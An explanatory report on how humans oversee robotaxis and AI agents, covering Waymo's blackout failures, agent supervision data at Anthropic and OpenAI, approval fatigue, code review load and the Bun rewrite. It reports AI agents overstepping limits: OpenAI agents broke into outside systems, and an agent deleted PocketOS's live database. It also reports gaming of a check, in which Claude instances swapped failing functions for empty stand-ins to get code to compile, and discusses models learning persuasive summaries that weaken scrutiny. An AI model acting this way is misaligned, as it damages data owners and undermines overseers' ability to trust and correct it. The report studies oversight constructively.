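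The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. From about 5 p.m. their requests for help far exceeded the usual volume, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie was already texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and at 5:46 p.m. he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

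Sharing remote assistants among many cars relies on the cars needing help independently of one another. On an ordinary day, one car meets a double-parked lorry and another meets a burst water main, so their requests arrive at different times. During the blackout, every car in the area met dark traffic signals and had the same rule about when to ask for help, so a single cause could overwhelm the assistants.

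In a hypothetical example, 500 cars each need one confirmation that takes an assistant 30 seconds. Spread evenly over an hour, these requests would keep about four assistants busy. If all 500 arrive together, the 70 assistants in Waymo's February staffing can clear 140 a minute, so 220 cars are still waiting after two minutes and the last gets its answer after four. Each car then drives on to another dark junction, where it may need another confirmation. The example assumes that all 70 assistants are free and certified for the task, and that no car in any other city needs them.

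The backlog probably also made itself worse, because a waiting car holds up traffic, and the congestion creates new situations in which other cars may send requests. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Assistants who deal with one car at a time are poorly placed to do this.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving away by itself. Staff or first responders had to move the others by hand, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases. (Its account of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis appears to confuse stops with cars.)

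The total of 1,593 probably overstates the number of cars waiting for an assistant. California's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary, and that the count may include stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour. The total also does not show how long each stop lasted. The length of time that cars obstructed traffic would be a better measure of the harm, but Waymo declined to give the city that information.

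At a conference with state officials on 9 January, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed at that meeting that its stoppage data, including the count, was confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later.

City staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. At a hearing on 2 March, the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said that her dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Fast Company later obtained public records on the calls, which took almost three hours in total, according to a summary of its findings by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. 911 calls rose by 40% during the blackout. The blackout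 overloaded the assistants, Waymo's hotline and the city's emergency lines at once, so none of them could easily take over work from the others.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The BART and Muni rail systems also had to cut services, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

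### More assistants or fewer requests

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". On this view, Waymo should have staffed for a surge or taken cars off the road sooner. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, also wanted a workforce that could expand quickly in an emergency. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the cars could have kept moving if Waymo had let them cross intersections without a remote assistant's confirmation.

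Riggs describes Waymo's main changes. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the context they need to cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals sets off an internal alert. Waymo has also promised to keep a line open to the city during large events, given its hotline staff more training, and begun to rank problems by urgency. At the hearing, its representatives would not say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

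Cutting requests is cheaper than employing extra assistants who would sit idle nearly all year, and for blackouts it may well be enough. However, the new alert covers one kind of request, and the next surge may have another cause. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads, start fires and damage the phone network, and a rule about traffic lights would solve few of those problems. When cars ask for fewer confirmations, people also have fewer chances to correct the cars' mistakes.

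A third option is to reduce the number of cars as soon as the assistants fall behind. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre if necessary. Waymo did not suspend its service until almost an hour after requests surged. One of its managers told the hearing that it had held off so that passengers could finish their trips. That is a reasonable aim, but a fleet can stop accepting new trips while it completes those already under way.

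At least 100 robotaxis also stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026. When stopped cars are waiting for answers, as most were in San Francisco, remote assistants can clear many a minute. When cars cannot drive or have lost their connection, someone has to go to each one. At 20 minutes per car, 100 cars would take more than 33 hours of roadside work. An operator that plans only for remote requests may therefore have far too few drivers to send out, even if it has enough assistants.

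### Work that falls on cities

Carroll told the hearing that her city's responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, which could delay help for people in mortal danger. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to move its cars. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved during the blackout, but that number leaves out the time dispatchers spent on the phone and any time firefighters lost getting past the cars.

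Some of this work arises on ordinary days, when San Francisco's traffic centre has had to contact Waymo about stopped cars often enough to create a category called "Driverless Car Incidents". *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) relays Fast Company's finding that these calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, with no sign of getting shorter. An assistant who answers a car in seconds may therefore save Waymo a great deal of labour, but each case that goes wrong takes about 20 minutes of a public employee's time.

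The records Fast Company collected also cover Austin and Phoenix. According to GSMinfo's summary, San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders in the United States and abroad to deal with its vehicles, and this training also counts as oversight work.

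The problem predates Waymo's present size. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City & County of San Francisco complained that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted, while the city's own records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. It also argued that eye contact, gestures and speaking to a driver in person are much faster than any substitute a robotaxi company offers.

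Nobody has published a full total of these public hours, so it is unclear whether they are significant compared with Waymo's own staff time. San Francisco also has little power to recover their cost or limit the fleet, because the state regulates robotaxis. Austin officials are in the same position and can do little more than forward residents' complaints to the company. The Minneapolis city council wants a human observer in the front seat of each car, which would return the ratio to one person per car.

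### The safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo defends its cars mainly by citing their crash record. It told Markey in a letter that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, the cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It claims a reduction of 88% for San Francisco alone. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but the differences are large.

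Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that streets in Waymo's cities have not become safer. Traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. (The article gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but its own numbers give 0.4%.) These totals are weak evidence against the cars because they depend mostly on other people's driving. The article's better objection is that robotaxis may add trips or draw passengers from public transport, which is safer still. Crash rates also don't count delayed ambulances or the work a fleet creates for other people.

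Waymo kept growing during 2026, reaching more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's summary of Fast Company's reporting. If it still had 70 assistants on duty, each would be responsible for at least 57 cars on average, but that staffing figure is from February and may well be out of date.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and similar incidents in May. Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless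 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents.

Remote assistance offers little protection against this sort of failure. Waymo's assistants respond to requests, and a car doesn't send one when its software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, so adding assistants or shortening the queue would not help. Someone else has to notice the mistake, such as a highway patrol officer or a road worker who has to get out of the way. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, three cars can make the same mistake in the same place.

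Engineers then have to fix the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. A robotaxi recall can be a software update to every car, which takes far less labour than calling thousands of vehicles into a garage. Waymo had already completed the update for obeying police officers who direct traffic, but it was still working on the one for closed freeway lanes.

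An update can also fail across a whole fleet. NHTSA is investigating whether an update Waymo made in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel of each car until it can show California that it has corrected the freeway problem.

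## How staff at Anthropic and OpenAI divide their attention among agents

A programmer who runs AI agents stays responsible for each one, from setting the task to judging the result, whereas a Waymo assistant answers a short question and moves on to the next car. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents and use them heavily, and in the autumn of 2026 both companies published measurements of how their own staff work with them. The agents produce far more than the staff could read, and they spend much of their time waiting for a reply.

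### Six agent hours for each hour of staff time

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines agent logs with calendars, internal messages, staff surveys, hiring records and interviews with 17 employees. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, and the other two work at MIT and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

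The study distinguishes interactive agents, which an employee directs in a session, from autonomous agents, which run without such direction. In March 2026, both kinds together worked more hours than the staff for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, the interactive agents alone worked six hours for every hour of staff time. In the company's research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

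At a ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour, the agents of an employee who works 40 hours a week log 240 hours. Six agents running throughout the working day would reach that total, but so would one or two running day and night. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many agents an employee has to keep in mind at once.

The interactive figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which may do most of the work. Anthropic's main internal platform had 30,000 agents in September, almost nine for each of the company's roughly 3,500 employees. If that many ran around the clock, they would work about 36 hours for every hour of staff time, six times the interactive figure.

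### Why the agents wait

Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents get done. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the six-to-one ratio includes this waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 hours per hour of staff time.

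The fan-out formula shows how agents could spend so much time waiting. Suppose an engineer has ten agents open, and each runs for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. A full round takes the engineer 50 minutes, so each agent runs for ten of every 50 minutes, or 20% of the time. The fan-out in this example is three. Three agents would get as much done as ten, because the engineer can handle 12 interventions an hour in either case.

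But a high waiting share can have a harmless explanation. If an agent works for three and three-quarter hours, stops at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m., it has spent 80% of the time waiting, even if its user answered promptly throughout the working day. Meals and meetings have the same effect on a smaller scale. The 80% would have to cover only the hours when the user was at work to distinguish an overloaded engineer from one who has gone home.

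Waiting agents may not cost the company much, either, since a coding agent uses no tokens while it waits for an answer. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). The effect of an idle agent depends on what other work needs its result.

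### 424 hours of reading a week

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need just to read what their agents write. They assumed that a token averages 0.75 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute, so an hour of reading covers 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. The table shows the study's results, as reported by Hochstein, and the number of tokens they imply.

| Department | Reading time for a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens written in the week |
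|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

Even an engineer who never slept could not read all the output, because a week has only 168 hours. Each engineer would need more than ten full-time readers, who would have no time left to correct anything. An engineer would get through 9% of the output by reading for the whole working week, and about 1% by reading for an hour a day.

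Engineers probably don't need to read most of the text they skip, because agents write out intermediate steps, commands and drafts that they later replace. An engineer mainly needs to see the finished change, the reasons for it and anything the agent did without being asked. Unrequested actions are the hardest to find because they could be anywhere in the text. An engineer who reads a random 1.2% of the output has a 1.2% chance of seeing a problem that appears in one place, and about a 70% chance of seeing one that appears in 100 separate places.

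The calculation could understate oversight work because it assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That speed suits ordinary prose, and people read code and contracts more slowly when looking for mistakes. But the figures are averages, so a few very heavy users could push the engineering figure well above what a typical engineer faces. The volume is plausible at 1.7 million tokens per working day, compared with the 1 million that Epoch AI estimated for the average Meta employee.

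### Sorting requests, writing specifications and using agents as reviewers

Employees respond to this load with "meta-work", the study's term for managing agents and building tools to keep track of them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

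These percentages are shares of sessions, so they don't measure hours of human work. They also understate the growth in meta-work, because the total number of sessions was rising too. Among non-technical staff, coding sessions rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. Even if total sessions only doubled between autumn and spring, meta-work sessions more than quadrupled.

Some employees have built an agent that sorts the requests coming from other agents. One engineer compared working with agents to looking after children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Sorting doesn't reduce the amount of work, but it can greatly shorten the wait for urgent requests. Suppose six-minute requests keep an engineer busy 90% of the time. If the engineer takes them in order of arrival, each waits 54 minutes on average. If one request in ten is urgent and the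 engineer always takes those first, the urgent ones wait about six minutes and the others wait 59, only five minutes longer than before. The benefit depends on the sorting agent recognising what is urgent, since an urgent request that it labels as routine waits longer than it would have without sorting.

Written specifications reduce the number of requests agents make. If 20 agents would each ask the same five-minute question, answering them all takes 100 minutes, while writing the answer into a specification beforehand might take half an hour. The commander in the OFFSET exercises also saved attention by giving one order to a whole group of robots. However, a mistake in the specification reaches all 20 agents, so it could cause correlated failures.

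Staff also have agents review each other's output, and some write performance reviews of their agents. A reviewing agent that passed on 5% of an average engineer's weekly output would still leave 21 hours of reading. To cut that to an hour a day, the agent would have to filter out almost 99% of the output, so its accuracy largely determines what people see.

Meetings take up some of the time that staff might otherwise give to agents. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Hochstein thinks the study supports an old principle of safety research, that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing the amount.

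### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI measures agent time in "agent-workdays" of eight running hours each. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, according to a Russian technology site's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A few months earlier, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's internal users were reaching 60 hours of agent time a day, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

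Use varies widely around these averages. In mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of tokens a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. In October the median was $2,400 and the top tenth started at $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The ratio between the two was no higher in October, at nearly ten to one, than in August, when it was almost twelve to one. It did rise between September and October, and OpenAI writes that its heaviest users are pulling further ahead.

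By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. These numbers may overstate how many agents each researcher dealt with directly. OpenAI's September count included sub-agents, which other agents start to handle part of a task, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If the October count did too, a researcher who launched one agent that started three others would be counted as running four, even if only the first ever asked the researcher a question.

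The agents still need frequent help. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Suppose a researcher runs 16 agents on such tasks, each agent finishes one task an hour, and half of the tasks need one intervention. The researcher would have to intervene eight times an hour, with at most 7.5 minutes for each intervention. Failed tasks would add to this work.

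By October agents were completing 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March, and 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. That leaves a person to help with 21 of every 100 monitoring tasks and 75 of every 100 serving-code tasks, so a single supervision ratio for all of OpenAI's research agents would be of little use.

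A researcher can't tell at a glance which tasks have failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete may contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Even at a success rate of 79%, someone or something has to check every result to find the 21 in 100 that failed.

Agents take some work away from people, and they also create some. OpenAI's researchers now bring fewer problems to an internal help channel, and one team has closed its staffed support sessions. But the effort staff documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly in response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. Much of that effort is research, so not all of it counts as supervision.

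### Running time and output

An agent's running time measures the effort put in, not the work finished. If three agents work on the same bug for an hour each and the engineer keeps one solution, the log records three hours for one repair. An agent that spends an afternoon on a wrong approach adds as many hours as one that spends the afternoon on a successful one. A faster model can finish the same amount of work in fewer agent hours.

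Staff may also run agents for reasons that have little to do with the results. Employees at Meta and OpenAI compete on internal leaderboards of token use, according to Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*, and managers at Meta and Shopify have begun to consider AI use in performance reviews. One Anthropic employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Employees under such pressure may well start another agent without having time to check its output.

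In Anthropic's study, output per employee rose between December 2025 and May 2026. Engineers made 5.1 times as many code commits (saved changes to a program), legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. The increases may differ partly because deals and hires depend on willing customers and candidates, while engineers using agents face almost no such limit on commits.

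A commit can also be trivial, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that more code isn't necessarily better code. In the first of two checks, they followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, comparing each engineer with their own earlier output and removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. Commits rose sharply after adoption, which rules out a simple company-wide trend as the explanation. But an engineer might adopt agents just as a large project begins, which would raise commits anyway.

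The second check compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It found no statistically significant difference in how much of each was deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but less so about faults that nobody has noticed, since code that nobody reads closely is less likely to be reversed.

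Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from their own logs, and no outsider has audited them. Both companies profit if customers believe that agents do a great deal of work, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. However, a company that wanted only to advertise would have little reason to publish some of the findings, such as the 25% success rate and the interventions in over half of the longer tasks. Anthropic also warned against treating productivity gains as proof of better business performance, according to People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*. OpenAI adds that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so success rates from different months may not cover the same kind of work.

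### How many agents one person can direct

Fan-out can be used to calculate the minimum time agents must run without help for a claim that one person runs many of them to be true. If each intervention takes five minutes, each agent must run without help for at least 15 minutes for one person to keep four going, or 75 minutes to keep 16 going. If the person wants to spend only half the day on interventions, those times rise to 35 minutes for four agents and 155 minutes for 16. Intervention time includes working out what an agent has been doing.

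There is less independent evidence about AI agents than there is research on robots and their operators. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing about 200 employees at an American technology company with no known stake in their findings. AI tools led people to take on more work, according to Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding*. Engineers had to clean up code that colleagues in other jobs had produced with AI, which would not appear as supervision in agent logs. The findings are preliminary and concern the intensity of work, not the maximum number of agents a person can oversee.

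Employees in that study also described sending a "quick last prompt" before a break. This habit may help explain Anthropic's waiting figure, since an agent that finishes in ten minutes will wait for the rest of a one-hour lunch.

Claims about much larger numbers of agents are mostly anecdotes. Deccan Herald describes programmers who set dozens of agents to work at once, but doesn't report how much of the output they checked or kept. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, told the paper that one agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week, and put his own use at 1 to 10 billion. By his figures, that is equivalent to between one and 14 agents running all week.

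## Approving, reviewing and repairing the work of coding agents

People can step in at three stages when a coding agent changes a program. The programmer may approve the agent's actions as it works, a colleague may review the finished code before it joins the main program, and an engineer may have to repair whatever fails once customers are using it. As agents write more code, some companies are relaxing the approvals and reviews, which leaves more errors to be caught by automated checks or repaired later.

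### Approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users handled this, and timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or more in late September 2025, and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

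Users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from checking every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

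Across all users, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% came from people who found it slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they corrected the agent in only about 3% of turns. They may also have interrupted more because they gave it harder tasks.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, but less often in complex work (67%) than in simple work (87%). Claude made these classifications from limited context and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

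If a person had to approve only the irreversible actions, they would review eight out of every 1,000 instead of all of them, and could give each one 125 times as much attention. Identifying those eight is hard because deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a copy exists elsewhere.

Asking people to approve everything works badly. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

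This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and programmers protecting their own data might be more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals to that check would have stopped only six more commands.

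A quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skips the prompts. People pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, though many of those rejections may reflect preference more than danger.

### Keeping the approver alert

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and argue that agents, as now designed, weaken the people who oversee them. Tired users may accept an explanation because it reads fluently. If the provider trains its models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easier to accept, which would weaken scrutiny further.

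Some of the proposed remedies are for the developers of agents, who could have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and make the agent stop before consequential steps. Deployers could make supervisors take breaks, and plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. They could also give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

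The paper contains no new experiment, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. Experiments support the idea that people defer to automated suggestions. One, by Buçinca and colleagues, found that requiring people to think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, though users may dislike systems that do this. The evidence that skills fade comes from other occupations, and includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and cite no trial that tests the remedies together.

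Anthropic's experiment with the testers fills part of this gap, since a dangerous command inserted into a session is a planted error of the kind proposed. It supports the diagnosis that repeated approvals are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether breaks, batches or a different interface would have helped the testers catch more.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within 12 months.

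The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

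AI use explains only part of this increase, because output was rising across the whole company. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods estimated that adoption raised output by an average of about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. It seems fairly clear that AI raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

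The volume mattered more to reviewers than the cause. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages give the following counts for every 100 pull requests before the mandate.

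| Human review | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but the steady number of commented reviews suggests that each person had limited time for detailed review and that the company could get more of it only by adding reviewers. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest, reaching 84% of pull requests.

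Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through detailed review.

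He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The share that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Because the volume of pull requests also doubled, however, the number left unmerged rose from about two per developer each month to nearly seven.

Stable revert rates could mean that reviewers had been spending time reviewing changes that didn't need review. They could also mean that faults are staying hidden, as could Anthropic's figures on deleted and reversed code. The data do not cover outages, security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain over the years. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

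Cost is one reason a company might have reviewers spend less time reading code. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per active developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, 15 minutes of reading costs $12.50 to $25, so a careful review can cost as much as the tokens used to write the change.

More code does not necessarily mean more software for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. With a 180% increase, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Slow reviews might explain some of the gap, but so might testing or decisions about what to sell. Without release records, He and colleagues could not tell how much the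 extra pull requests gave customers.

### Tests in place of reading

Supporters of lighter review argue that people read code mainly to find mistakes, and that machines can find many of them more cheaply. Tests run a program and compare its results with the correct ones. Type checks reject some errors before the program runs, and a staged release gives a new version to a few users first.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that depended heavily on such checks. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and in May 2026 he had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with 64 instances of Claude running at once in some stages. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used one of Anthropic's unreleased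 models, so he has an interest in the project's success.

The translation added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read them. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million individual checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects code with many of the memory errors that occurred in the old version. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change.

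Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading samples of their output. When he found a recurring fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. One person could supervise 64 instances this way because a single correction reached all of them. For example, after he asked for code that would compile, some instances replaced functions containing errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing instances to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

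In the first full test run, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and the new version passed on all six supported platforms by 14 May.

Early reports from users were mostly good. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that it started faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found traces of the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it had shipped. Prisma, a database company, tested the new version for its own service and found that it did not reproduce a memory leak and a deadlock seen in the old one.

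*GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails*, a log of Bun's development, lists follow-up fixes to the Rust translation, two faults that made programs hang while loading other code, and 36 security fixes made on a single day. It gives no cause for the hangs or the security problems, so they may be unrelated to the translation. Bun reports fixing more than 2,900 issues in version 1.4, the first full release in Rust, and another 202 in version 1.4.1. Those totals include old faults, so they can't be used to calculate how often the translation failed.

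According to the technology site devtake, the new code also had about 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which Rust allows operations that the compiler cannot fully check. Sumner plans to reduce their number gradually, so some of the work of making the code safe comes after the 11 days.

Bun was a favourable case for testing code instead of reading it, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, and AI use roughly doubled the number of feature pull requests per developer at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the same agent writes a feature and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Someone still has to check that the tests match what users need.

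A staged release can reveal some faults that tests miss. By the rule of three, a trial of 30,000 sessions is very likely to trigger a fault that occurs in one session in 10,000. But a user has to notice the fault and report it, which is unlikely if the program stores the wrong value without showing an error. A staged release also doesn't stop an agent that can change live systems directly.

### Repairing faults and restoring data

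Ordinary repair work also increased at the company He and colleagues studied. They estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether agents had created more bugs or made old ones easier to fix. Their only direct comparison is somewhat reassuring. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely than after other changes to follow up with a bug fix rather than another feature.

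Repairs can be much more urgent when an agent deletes data. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion also removed the backups, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same place as the data. PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old. Crane discovered the loss and helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

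The deployer, its customers and a hosting company that had not chosen to run the agent therefore repaired the damage. Switching the agent off would have prevented further damage, but neither that nor a better model from the AI provider would have restored the lost bookings.

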